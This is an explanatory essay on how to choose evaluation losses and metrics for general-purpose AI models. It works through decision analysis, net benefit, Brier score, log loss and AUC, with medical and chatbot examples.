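# Choosing evaluation losses for general-purpose AI models

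## Losses, uses and general-purpose models

An evaluation loss is a rule that assigns a penalty to each output of a model, given what turned out to be true or what somebody needed. People who test AI models use such rules to summarize many right, wrong and half-right outputs as a number, which helps them compare models or decide whether one is fit to deploy. The choice of rule matters because some errors do more harm than others. A spam filter that lets an advertisement through wastes a few seconds of somebody's time, but if it hides a job offer, that person may lose the job.

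Decision-analytic evaluation is a well-developed way to choose the loss for a model with one job. Evaluators work out the consequences of the model's errors in that job and set the penalties to match. This is difficult for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, because people use the same model for thousands of different jobs. An error that is trivial in one job can be disastrous in another, so no single job can determine the penalties.

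### Loss, expected loss and regret

The simplest evaluation loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average over a set of test cases is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that accuracy therefore treats all errors as equally serious. In criminal sentencing, it counts a wrongful imprisonment as much as a wrongful release.

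Developers also use a loss to train a model, and this training loss differs from an evaluation loss even when the formula is the same. The training procedure reduces the training loss step by step by adjusting the model's internal parameters. For a language model, the loss usually measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Developers pick training losses largely because they are smooth, as Flores and colleagues note, which lets a computer work out which small adjustment will reduce the loss. A smooth loss does not necessarily track what users care about.

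Two experiments from 2026 show that a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide language model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The wide model reached a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models in five groups, where the models in each group differed in only one training setting. Models with a lower loss on held-out text tended to reason more accurately after further training, but three of the five groups contained pairs in which the model with the higher loss was more accurate. Loss is therefore a decent rough guide to usefulness, but a poor way to choose between two models that are close.

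Since nobody knows in advance how a given case will turn out, evaluators work with the expected loss: the loss under each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. If $L(a,s)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when the true state of the world is $s$, and $p(s)$ is the probability of that state, the expected loss of the action is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s).$$

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses the example of someone deciding from a weather forecast whether to take an umbrella. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a loss of 1 whatever the weather, getting soaked has a loss of 10, and the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Taking the umbrella then has an expected loss of 1, and leaving it at home has an expected loss of 3. Taking it is the right decision, even if the day turns out to be dry.

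Regret is the loss someone incurs beyond that of a stated comparator, so its value depends on which comparator is chosen. On a dry day, the person who carried the umbrella has a regret of 1 against someone who knew the weather in advance, and 0 against someone who made the best possible use of the same forecast. Flores and colleagues use the first kind of comparator, perfect prediction with zero loss. A third option, often the practical one when choosing between models, is the best model available for the same job.

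### The four parts of a use

The umbrella problem has a solution only because somebody specified it completely. A use, meaning a decision or task in a particular setting, needs the same treatment, and it has four parts:

- the actions that people (or software) can take on the strength of the model's output;
- the outcomes that may turn out to be the case;
- the costs of each action under each outcome;
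- the population, meaning the people or cases the model will meet and how often each outcome occurs among them.

This is close to the standard formal definition of a decision problem. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a set of actions, a set of states, a loss function, and a probability distribution that links the states to the available information. Its running example is a doctor who sees patients remotely and gets a model's reading of a photographed skin condition. If psoriasis is more likely than melanoma, a doctor who wants to be right as often as possible should choose psoriasis, but one who wants to do well by the patient may still follow up as if it were melanoma, because delay does much more harm if the patient has melanoma. If a medical student revising for an exam uses the same model on the same photograph, the output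 is the same, but the reasons for caution largely disappear.

Leaving out part of the problem undermines an evaluation. Hullman, Kale and Hartline reviewed 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people make decisions with AI assistance. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision. In the rest, participants had to guess at some part of the problem, such as how the researchers would score them, so participants who guessed differently were solving different problems. The same thing happens to a model when testers score it without saying what the score is for.

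### A sepsis predictor and a chatbot

The Epic Sepsis Model comes close to the ideal case for decision-analytic evaluation because the possible actions, the outcomes, the consequences of errors and the population are all easy to name. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals want to catch early. The software, sold by the health-records company Epic, gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score sets off an alert. Staff can respond to a patient or not, and the patient either develops sepsis, by published clinical criteria, or does not. A missed case delays treatment, while a false alarm takes up clinicians' time. The population consists of adults in the emergency department or on the wards.

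With that much fixed, a test result can be interpreted. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. About 3.3% of the encounters involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of those cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, depending on the site, or roughly four to eight flagged patients for each real case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how a hospital weighs a missed case against an unnecessary check. Clinicians can disagree about that weighting, but they can identify it as the source of their disagreement.

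The population matters even here. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. Both used the same software to predict the same outcome, and Epic's model had been tuned on each site's own historical patients.

A chatbot has no such list of four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI systems as software that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas other systems specialise in one function or domain. The legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text of the EU AI Act, is also based on what a model can do. The model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and developers must be able to build it into many different products. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, put more weight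 on how developers make such models. Developers train the models to fill in missing words in enormous amounts of text, with no further task in mind, and the models become able to do many other things as a result.

According to Wang and colleagues, testers of a task-specific system know what to measure, because the system has an objective, and which inputs to cover, because it will only receive inputs for its task. They can also check each other's results. A general-purpose model has no such objective or limit on its inputs, so testers fall back on broad abilities such as "reasoning", whose connection to performance in any actual job is often tenuous. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) adds that, although people have always used products in ways the makers never planned, the makers of these systems often leave the range of uses open on purpose.

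The range of uses is wide in practice too. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming is a relatively small share. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* puts making and analysing images and other media at 7.8% of messages after April 2026. More than 5% of messages concern health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Many of those are questions about insurance, but in an OpenAI survey reported by Healthcare Dive, 55% said they had used AI to check or explore symptoms. Seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours (OpenAI, *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, 2026), when a doctor who might catch a mistake is harder to reach.

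There is no natural way to count a model's uses. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a system looks more or less general depending on how finely one describes what it is for. If "social media" counts as a use, a language model has a great many uses, but so does an encryption algorithm, which nobody calls general-purpose AI. If the language model is described as a next-word predictor, it has only one use. "Health questions" could be a single use or several hundred, and any method that gives each use a weight depends on that choice.

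Even within a single use, free text is harder to evaluate than an output that is either right or wrong, such as a sepsis alert. A written summary can express the same fact in many valid ways, and it can also leave out the one piece of evidence that mattered. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, points out that the whole can mislead even when no single element is false. Someone then has to judge how bad that is, which depends on what the reader was going to do with the summary.

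### Two models and three uses

In an invented example, two general-purpose models, A and B, are each used to draft emails, review computer code, and triage symptoms, which means advising people how urgently their symptoms need care. We assume that the expected cost of errors per request is already known and expressed in a common unit, such as euros.

| Use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Email drafting | 1 | 2 |
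| Code review | 2 | 4 |
| Symptom triage | 30 | 10 |

Neither model is better for every use. A's loss is half of B's on emails and code, but three times B's on triage. A model's regret is how much its loss exceeds that of the better model for the same use. B has a regret of 1 on emails and 2 on code, and A has a regret of 20 on triage. A software company with no interest in medicine should take A, and a telephone health service should take B. But a regulator, or a newspaper that wants to publish a ranking, has no particular use on which to base a choice.

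Real models cross over in this way. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) had a pool of language models write new test questions in four domains, answer them and grade one another. Three different models each came first in at least one domain, and a single overall ranking would have picked the wrong model for users in three of the four. The candidates were mostly small, older models, so the particular winners matter little now. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) examined about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the one they prefer. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 in votes on Afro-Asiatic languages. Sorting the votes by language made the rankings much sharper, while sorting them by task made little difference. Votes record which answer people preferred, not how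 much harm an error did them, but the result suggests that a use should be defined by its population as well as its task.

Back to the table. Getting from it to a verdict takes two choices, and it is easy to make either one without noticing.

One is the choice of loss within each use. The table doesn't show this choice, but its numbers depend on it. Suppose that in 10,000 triage requests model A misses 14 emergencies and sends 200 people to hospital unnecessarily, while the more cautious model B misses 2 and sends 600. If a missed emergency costs €20,000 and a needless visit €100, A's errors cost €300,000 and B's €100,000, which gives the 30 and 10 per request in the table. If a missed emergency costs €2,000 instead, A's cost falls to 4.8 per request and B's to 6.4, so A becomes the better model for triage as well. The models' behaviour is the same in both cases, and the ranking changes only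 because of the cost ratio, which is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss.

The other is the rule for combining the uses, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on every number in the table. If 1,000 requests consist of 900 emails, 90 code reviews and 10 symptom questions, A's total loss is 1,380 and B's is 2,260. If they consist of 800 emails, 100 code reviews and 100 symptom questions, A's total is 4,000 and B's is 3,000. Someone who distrusts totals might compare only each model's worst row and choose B whatever the mix. Someone else might count the rows where each model does better and choose A.

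A sepsis predictor has only one use, so the second choice hardly comes up because there is nothing to combine. For products of that kind, lawyers and regulators in the EU normally settle both choices through the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, as the system's instructions, marketing and technical documents show. Once the provider has named that one use, evaluators can base the loss on its consequences.

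## Weighting errors by their consequences in one stated use

Medical statisticians have developed decision-analytic evaluation furthest, usually for problems with two actions and two outcomes: a doctor treats a patient or doesn't, and the patient has the disease or doesn't. "Treating" can mean any intervention, including a further test. A false positive leads the doctor to treat a healthy patient, and a false negative leaves an ill patient untreated.

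### From costs to a threshold

Call the cost of a false positive $c$ and the cost of a false negative $1-c$. The two add up to 1 only for convenience, because doubling both would not change which action is cheaper. If a patient is ill with probability $p$, treatment is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected loss is $(1-p)c$. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $p(1-c)$. The doctor should therefore treat when

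$$p(1-c) > (1-p)c.$$

Adding $pc$ to both sides gives $p > c$. So $c$ is both the cost of a false positive and the threshold, the probability above which acting is worthwhile. The cost ratio, $c/(1-c)$, is the same threshold expressed as odds. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the cost ratio is 1/9, $c$ is 0.1, and the doctor should treat anyone whose risk exceeds 10%.

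The umbrella problem has the same threshold. Its losses are 1 for carrying the umbrella and 10 for being caught in the rain without it, but its cost ratio is one to nine. Someone who knew it would rain would still have to carry the umbrella, so being caught without it is only 9 worse than the best choice. Flores and colleagues trace this way of counting losses to Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings. A precaution has a cost $C$ whether or not the bad event happens, the event causes a loss $L$ if nobody took the precaution, and the threshold is $C/L$.

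In the symptom triage example, the threshold is about 0.5% if a missed emergency costs €20,000 and nearly 5% if it costs €2,000. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

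The rule assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to be ill. Dividing every prediction of a good cancer model by ten would still leave patients in the right order, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy he needed.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned the threshold rule into a method for scoring models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They started from the assumption that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs the two errors. Their score, net benefit, is

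$$\text{NB}(c) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $TP$ the number of true positives (ill patients the model flags) and $FP$ the number of false positives. False negatives need no term of their own, because each one already means one true positive fewer.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test that comes back either positive or negative. The test flags 80 of the 100 patients who are ill and 200 of the 900 who are healthy. If a positive result leads to a mild treatment that is worth having once the risk of illness reaches 10%, the net benefit is $0.08 - 0.2 \times 1/9$, or about 0.058. That is as good as finding 58 ill patients per 1,000 without treating anyone unnecessarily. If a positive result leads to an operation that makes sense only above a risk of 30%, the net benefit is $0.08 - 0.2 \times 3/7$, or about −0.006. Patients would then be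 slightly better off if the hospital ignored the test and operated on nobody.

| Threshold | Follow the test | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.006 | −0.286 | 0 |

Using the test also does harm at a threshold of 2%, compared with treating everyone. Of the 280 patients who test positive, 80 are ill (28.6%), as are 20 of the 720 who test negative (2.8%). A doctor whose threshold lies between those percentages should treat only the patients who test positive. If the threshold lies outside that range, the right action is the same for both groups, so following the test can only make things worse.

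### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Moving along the curve changes the weight given to each false positive. If the model gives probabilities rather than a yes-or-no result, it also changes which patients are classified as positive.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, use the example of 100 men with raised PSA, a blood protein that can be a sign of prostate cancer. Of these men, 25 have a high-grade cancer that needs treatment. Doctors currently biopsy all 100. With a new marker, they would biopsy only 72 and find 22 of the cancers. Relying on the marker would therefore miss three cancers and spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy.

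Whether that is a good trade depends on how many biopsies a urologist considers worth doing to find one cancer. An answer of ten means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, or a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, the net benefit is 16.7% for giving everyone a biopsy and 16.4% for using the marker. At 20%, the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5% compared with 6.3%. The two are equal at a threshold just below 11%, where 25 unnecessary biopsies are exactly as bad as three missed cancers.

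Doctors need to agree only on a range of reasonable thresholds. The urologist in the example uses 10% and has colleagues who would do a biopsy at 6% or 7%. Anything below 5% seems too low, partly because the biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of patients. Some older patients might wait until their risk reached 15%, but hardly anyone would refuse at 20%. If one model has the highest net benefit from 5% to 20%, doctors can adopt it without agreeing on a single threshold. The method can also rule a model out. When researchers tested two models of cardiovascular risk on British patients, the well-known Framingham model had zero or negative net benefit at one widely used threshold, and the newer QRISK model did better.

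### The costs inside familiar metrics

Evaluators who don't say how they weight errors are still choosing a weighting. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy equals one minus twice the regret at $c = 1/2$, where regret is measured against perfect prediction. In the example of 1,000 patients, the test classifies 780 correctly, while treating nobody is the correct decision for 900. An evaluator who relied on accuracy would therefore reject the test, even for the mild treatment, where it does a lot of good.

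The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. It doesn't look like a statement about costs, but it is one. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of $s$, and imagine a crowd of doctors whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the patient is healthy, the doctors with thresholds below $s$ treat unnecessarily, and each incurs a loss of $c$. If the patient is ill, the doctors with thresholds above $s$ fail to treat, and each incurs a loss of $1-c$. The crowd's average loss in the two cases is

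$$\int_0^s c\,dc = \frac{s^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2}.$$

Each is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average regret over all values of $c$, with every value counting equally. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two in their main text and include it in an appendix. It has no effect on rankings.)

Log loss, the other common score for probabilities, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It comes from the same calculation if each threshold gets a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$. The two integrals become $-\ln(1-s)$ and $-\ln s$. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1%, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0% or 100%. Thresholds between 1% and 10% count for as much in total as those between 50% and 92%. Log loss is therefore more sensitive than the Brier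 score to errors that matter in a use like symptom triage, where the threshold might be 0.5%.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, so forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. For yes-or-no outcomes, and subject to some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of decision problems like the ones above. Every such mixture is also a proper scoring rule, because the true probability leads to the best action in each decision problem, and reporting it is therefore best for the mixture. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) attributes the original result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and its generalisation to Schervish in 1989. The philosopher Levinstein describes this as assigning a loss to a belief by averaging over the good and bad decisions someone might base on it.

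Savage found an essentially equivalent description in 1971, in which each proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the function is $t^2$ for the Brier score and $t\ln t + (1-t)\ln(1-t)$ for log loss. The second derivative of each function gives the weights again, which are constant for the Brier score and $1/(t(1-t))$ for log loss. Different proper scoring rules often rank the same forecasts differently, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one in general. Without a stated use, an evaluator has to pick a weighting anyway or guard against the worst case over all scoring rules.

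AUC, another popular metric, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC is also an average over thresholds, with weights that depend on the model's own predictions. If the model gives many patients a risk near 5%, thresholds near 5% count heavily, regardless of how harmful it is to miss the disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this weighting undesirable. AUC is easier to defend when a hospital has limited intensive care beds and mainly needs to know which patients are most at risk.

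Flores and colleagues also surveyed which metrics researchers use. They collected 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and CHIL (health). They used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify papers with binary classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) and list their metrics. Of the papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported AUC. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML.

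A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reread the papers Haiku had picked out and confirmed the general pattern, and the researchers checked a handful by hand. The figures for accuracy and AUC look reliable, but those for proper scoring rules are less certain because the list of metrics Haiku was supposed to choose from omitted the Brier score, although it included mean squared error and cross-entropy (another name for log loss).

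### The dispute over the Brier score

A score that covers every threshold from 0 to 1 can mislead when only low thresholds make sense. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the example of cancer surgery where the disease has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly benign, but if the surgeon misses the spread, the cancer comes back, so a reasonable threshold for removing them is low, perhaps 5%. There are two tests for the spread. One detects 95% of cases but correctly clears only 50% of the patients without spread, while the other detects 50% and clears 95%.

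A surgeon should prefer the first test, which is more sensitive and has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. But its Brier score is 0.41, far worse than the other test's 0.14 (lower is better) and worse even than the 0.20 from assuming that nobody has the disease. These scores treat each test result as a prediction of 0% or 100%. If the prediction is instead the actual share of patients with that result who are ill, the gap shrinks, but the first test still scores worse, at 0.139 against 0.117.

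Assel and colleagues blame the Brier score's dependence on prevalence. Most patients are healthy, so a test that rarely raises false alarms gets a good score. Flores and colleagues instead blame averaging over thresholds that no clinician would use, and the results support them. The sensitive test causes less regret at thresholds below 20%, and the other test causes less above 20%. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1, so four-fifths of the weight falls above 20%, but the surgeon's threshold is certainly not in that range. Prevalence still matters, but it produces the wrong ranking here because the weights on the two errors don't reflect their consequences in this surgery.

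Their solution is to keep the Brier score but average only over a plausible range of thresholds, from $a$ to $b$. The computation is easy. With a range of 5% to 20%, the evaluator replaces every prediction above 20% with 20% and every prediction below 5% with 5%. This is called clipping, and it loses nothing relevant, since a doctor whose threshold lies inside the range would treat a patient with a 60% risk and one with a 20% risk alike. If $y$ is the outcome and $s$ the prediction, the average regret is

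$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\text{clip}(s))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\big]\Big).$$

The second term removes the error that even perfect predictions would have after clipping. The bounded score is still proper, but it no longer rewards a forecaster for distinguishing a 40% risk from an 80% one. *Brier Curves* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) had already suggested a similar "partial Brier score" over a restricted range.

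Flores and colleagues reran the lymph node example with thresholds from 5% to 20%. The bounded scores below use the same scale as the ordinary Brier score, so they are twice the average regret.

| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
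| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The sensitive test now correctly ranks first. Treating everyone falls below the specific test because it does badly towards the top of the range, whereas it ranked above the specific test by net benefit at 5%.

The rerun also included four models that give probabilities, but their results do not match the original. Assel and colleagues reported that the well-calibrated model had the best Brier score of the four, 0.139. In the rerun, the model labeled well-calibrated scores 0.17, worse than the 0.15 for one that underestimates risk. Shifting a calibrated model's predictions away from the truth cannot improve its expected Brier score, so the new simulation probably contains an error. The results for the two tests do match the original, and they are enough to support the point.

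The range of thresholds can change which model scores best, as a case with real data shows. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but they set the threshold for high risk differently, at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained an ordinary prediction model and a second version tailored to decisions at a 2% threshold. Over the full range, the second model had a much worse Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263. Between 1.66% and 3%, its bounded score was about 18% lower than that of any alternative, so a clinic choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that best suited its decision.

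The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Assel and colleagues use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building a model, and acknowledge that they did not test versions that weight errors by their consequences. Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit when the threshold is known and the bounded score when it is known only to lie within a range. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* also advises researchers to report the Brier score with other measures, such as net benefit.

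### Adding up results across thresholds

Averaging the height of a decision curve over the plausible range of thresholds can rank models differently from the bounded Brier score, because the two methods change the weights on errors differently as the threshold rises. Net benefit always counts a true positive as 1 and gives false positives more weight as the threshold rises, while the Brier score keeps the sum of the two error weights fixed. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that both methods always pick the same model at any single threshold, so the difference matters only when someone combines several thresholds.

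Which assumption is right depends on why the thresholds differ. In Millard and colleagues' analysis, the harms of the two errors add up to the treatment's benefit to an ill patient. If patients are all considering the same treatment and differ only in how much they mind its side effects, this sum is the same for everyone, and the Brier score's assumption is reasonable. But suppose one threshold is for lifestyle advice and a higher one is for the same advice plus statins, which lower cholesterol. The combination prevents more heart disease, so the sum is larger, and evaluators should work out the harms for each treatment.

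A related tool from computer science, the cost curve, plots a model's expected loss against the costs of errors and the prevalence of the condition, which helps when a model moves to a new population. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) compares a very simple rule with a more complex decision tree on Japanese credit applications. With equal error costs, the tree makes fewer errors if less than 44.5% of applications deserve approval, and the simple rule makes fewer if more do.

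Cost curves usually assume that users will find the best threshold for each situation, which makes a badly calibrated model look better than it is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead set the threshold equal to $c$, as someone who trusted the model would. The area under the resulting curve equals the Brier score, and the gap between the two curves shows how much recalibration could help. But the area is an average over every possible cost. Drummond and Holte quote a 1999 warning from Adams and Hand that a summary over all cost ratios is "worthless" if two models' curves cross and the real cost ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing.

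### Disputed costs and different patients

A common objection to decision-analytic evaluation is that the costs are subjective. *Decision curve analysis revisited* accepts that the threshold typically varies between clinicians and between patients. Vickers and his co-authors reply that nobody can use a prediction without a threshold. If a model puts a patient's risk at 40% and the doctor doesn't know whether that is high or low, the model can't help with the decision, and there is no point in asking how useful it is. Using a metric like accuracy doesn't avoid the judgment, because it fixes the costs implicitly.

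This is a good reply, but it leaves open who chooses the range, and that choice can decide the result. In the prostate example, doctors who consider only thresholds of 5% to 10% should ignore the marker and biopsy everyone, while those who consider only 12% to 20% should use it. A decision curve at least shows both groups how the best choice depends on the threshold, which a single average would hide.

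Another objection is that patients differ. If they differ only in their preferences, a range of thresholds can cover them. Vickers and colleagues stress that a decision curve is for deciding whether doctors should use the model at all, across the whole population. Each patient can still choose a threshold in the consulting room. The decision is clear when one model is best across the whole range, but different patients need different strategies when the curves cross.

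Weighting errors is harder when patients differ in how much they stand to gain or lose. A younger man with prostate cancer may have more years of life to gain from early detection, and an older man faces a higher risk of complications from a biopsy. Net benefit counts a detected cancer the same in both men, and Assel and colleagues list this kind of variation among its limitations. Evaluators can weight errors separately for each age group, as Millard and colleagues' analysis suggests, but they then need evidence about each group. For prostate screening, Millard and colleagues found very little evidence on men under 50 or over 70.

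Doctors and patients also don't always act on the threshold they have agreed on. An anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest follow-up studies of how doctors use a model and what happens to their patients.

All of these replies depend on knowing what action the prediction will lead to. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues consider a threshold of 2% or 3% doubtful for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. Someone who knows only that a model predicts cancer can't tell whether 3% belongs in the range of thresholds.

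## What can be said about a model before its use is named

For a model with one job, the consequences of errors in that job settle the loss. The argument that nothing similar can settle it for a general-purpose model runs as follows:

1. Judging a model, by ranking it or declaring it fit to deploy, requires an evaluation loss.
2. A loss that reflects the consequences of errors requires a use.
3. A general-purpose model has no single use.
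4. Therefore, a general-purpose model has no single correct evaluation.

The argument needs a fourth premise, that different uses favour different models, as emails and triage do for models A and B. If one model were better than another in every use, people could agree on the ranking without agreeing on a use. The three stated premises are also open to challenge.

### Describing a model without ranking it

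Some evaluations describe what a model can do without giving a verdict on it. *ADeLe*, a method Microsoft developed with Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València, describes tasks by how much they demand of abilities such as reasoning and domain knowledge, and describes models by the same abilities. Evaluators can compare the two profiles to predict how a model will do on a new task. The paper behind the method, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), argues that the usual benchmark totals don't show what a model can or can't do, because they depend on the benchmark as well as the model.

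Neither a profile like this nor a count of errors requires a cost ratio. The numbers of missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits for models A and B don't depend on whether a missed emergency costs €2,000 or €20,000. But to choose between the models, a health service still needs to decide how many unnecessary visits it would accept to avoid one missed emergency.

Evaluators can learn a lot about a model before anyone names a use, but they can't choose between models from that knowledge alone. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed template for documenting evaluations, treats choosing a model for an application as a separate purpose from checking whether a model is ready to deploy, and warns that design priorities often conflict. Even describing a model requires choosing what to measure. An evaluator who counts missed emergencies rather than spelling mistakes presumably does so because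 they expect people to act on the model's advice.

### Losses that look neutral

Accuracy and log loss look neutral because an evaluator can calculate them without mentioning a use, but each one implies particular costs.

Log loss has the better claim to neutrality because it also measures information, but it too corresponds to a particular activity. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) treats it as the score in a betting game. A gambler's shortfall against an ideal forecaster is proportional to the total extra loss from the gambler's decisions across all thresholds, with extreme thresholds counting most. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital has no particular reason to weight errors this way.

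Both metrics also imply a particular mix of inputs, because they are averages over test cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 10% were ill, and assuming that everyone was healthy was more accurate than using the test. If half had been ill, the test would have been 79% accurate, and assuming that everyone was healthy would have been 50% accurate. The ranking reverses even though the test is the same. Flores and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the share of positive cases stays fixed between training and deployment, which is reasonable for one hospital but not for a chatbot.

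For a language model, log loss is usually an average over tokens. A digit in a drug dose therefore adds no more to the loss than a comma to which the model gave the same probability. The choice of test text also determines how much weight medicine gets relative to football.

### Narrow products built on general models

A product can have a narrow purpose even if the model inside it doesn't. If a hospital buys a tool that only summarises discharge letters, evaluators can list its actions, outcomes, costs and population much as they would for a sepsis predictor. So decision-analytic evaluation is still possible for many products built on general-purpose models.

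Evaluating a model for a specific use doesn't help a developer who supplies the same model to a hospital, a law firm and a games studio, or anyone comparing models before those products exist. It also doesn't cover chatbots, which are general-purpose products. Results for one product don't carry over easily to another, because companies adapt the model through prompts and further training. According to Wang and colleagues, these changes can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same task.

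They argue more broadly that evaluations of general-purpose systems lose three properties that people had come to expect: a clear target, a proper scope and reproducibility. Developers of a task-specific system can hold back some cases with known outcomes and test the system on them. Testers of a general-purpose model instead write scenarios, typically multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, that are supposed to represent abilities such as reasoning. Small differences in set-up can change the model's answers.

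Wang and colleagues also call testing a model on its own a "framing trap", a term for ignoring the people and institutions around a technical system. Harm comes from the model and its setting together, so testing the model alone can't reveal it. Their example is S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.

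The points about target and scope are convincing. They apply even to programming, which ought to be an easy case because a computer can check whether code passes a set of tests. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* cites a 2025 experiment by Rein in which code that passed such checks was often still unfit for use. The testers had a precise target, but not the one that mattered to the people who would have used the code.

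Reproducibility seems less of a separate problem. A team can fix the model version, the prompts and the questions so that another team can repeat the test. But without a defined target and scope, neither team can show that a different, equally reasonable set-up would give the same result. Task-specific systems can have this problem too, as with the sepsis predictor, whose thresholds were very different at two hospitals. S.B. 1047 at least named a kind of harm, which gives testers more of a target than "reasoning" does.

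### Generality as the thing to measure

Perhaps testers should stop looking for a use and measure generality itself. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend this as an alternative to measuring intelligence. They define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance,

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is its performance on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task.

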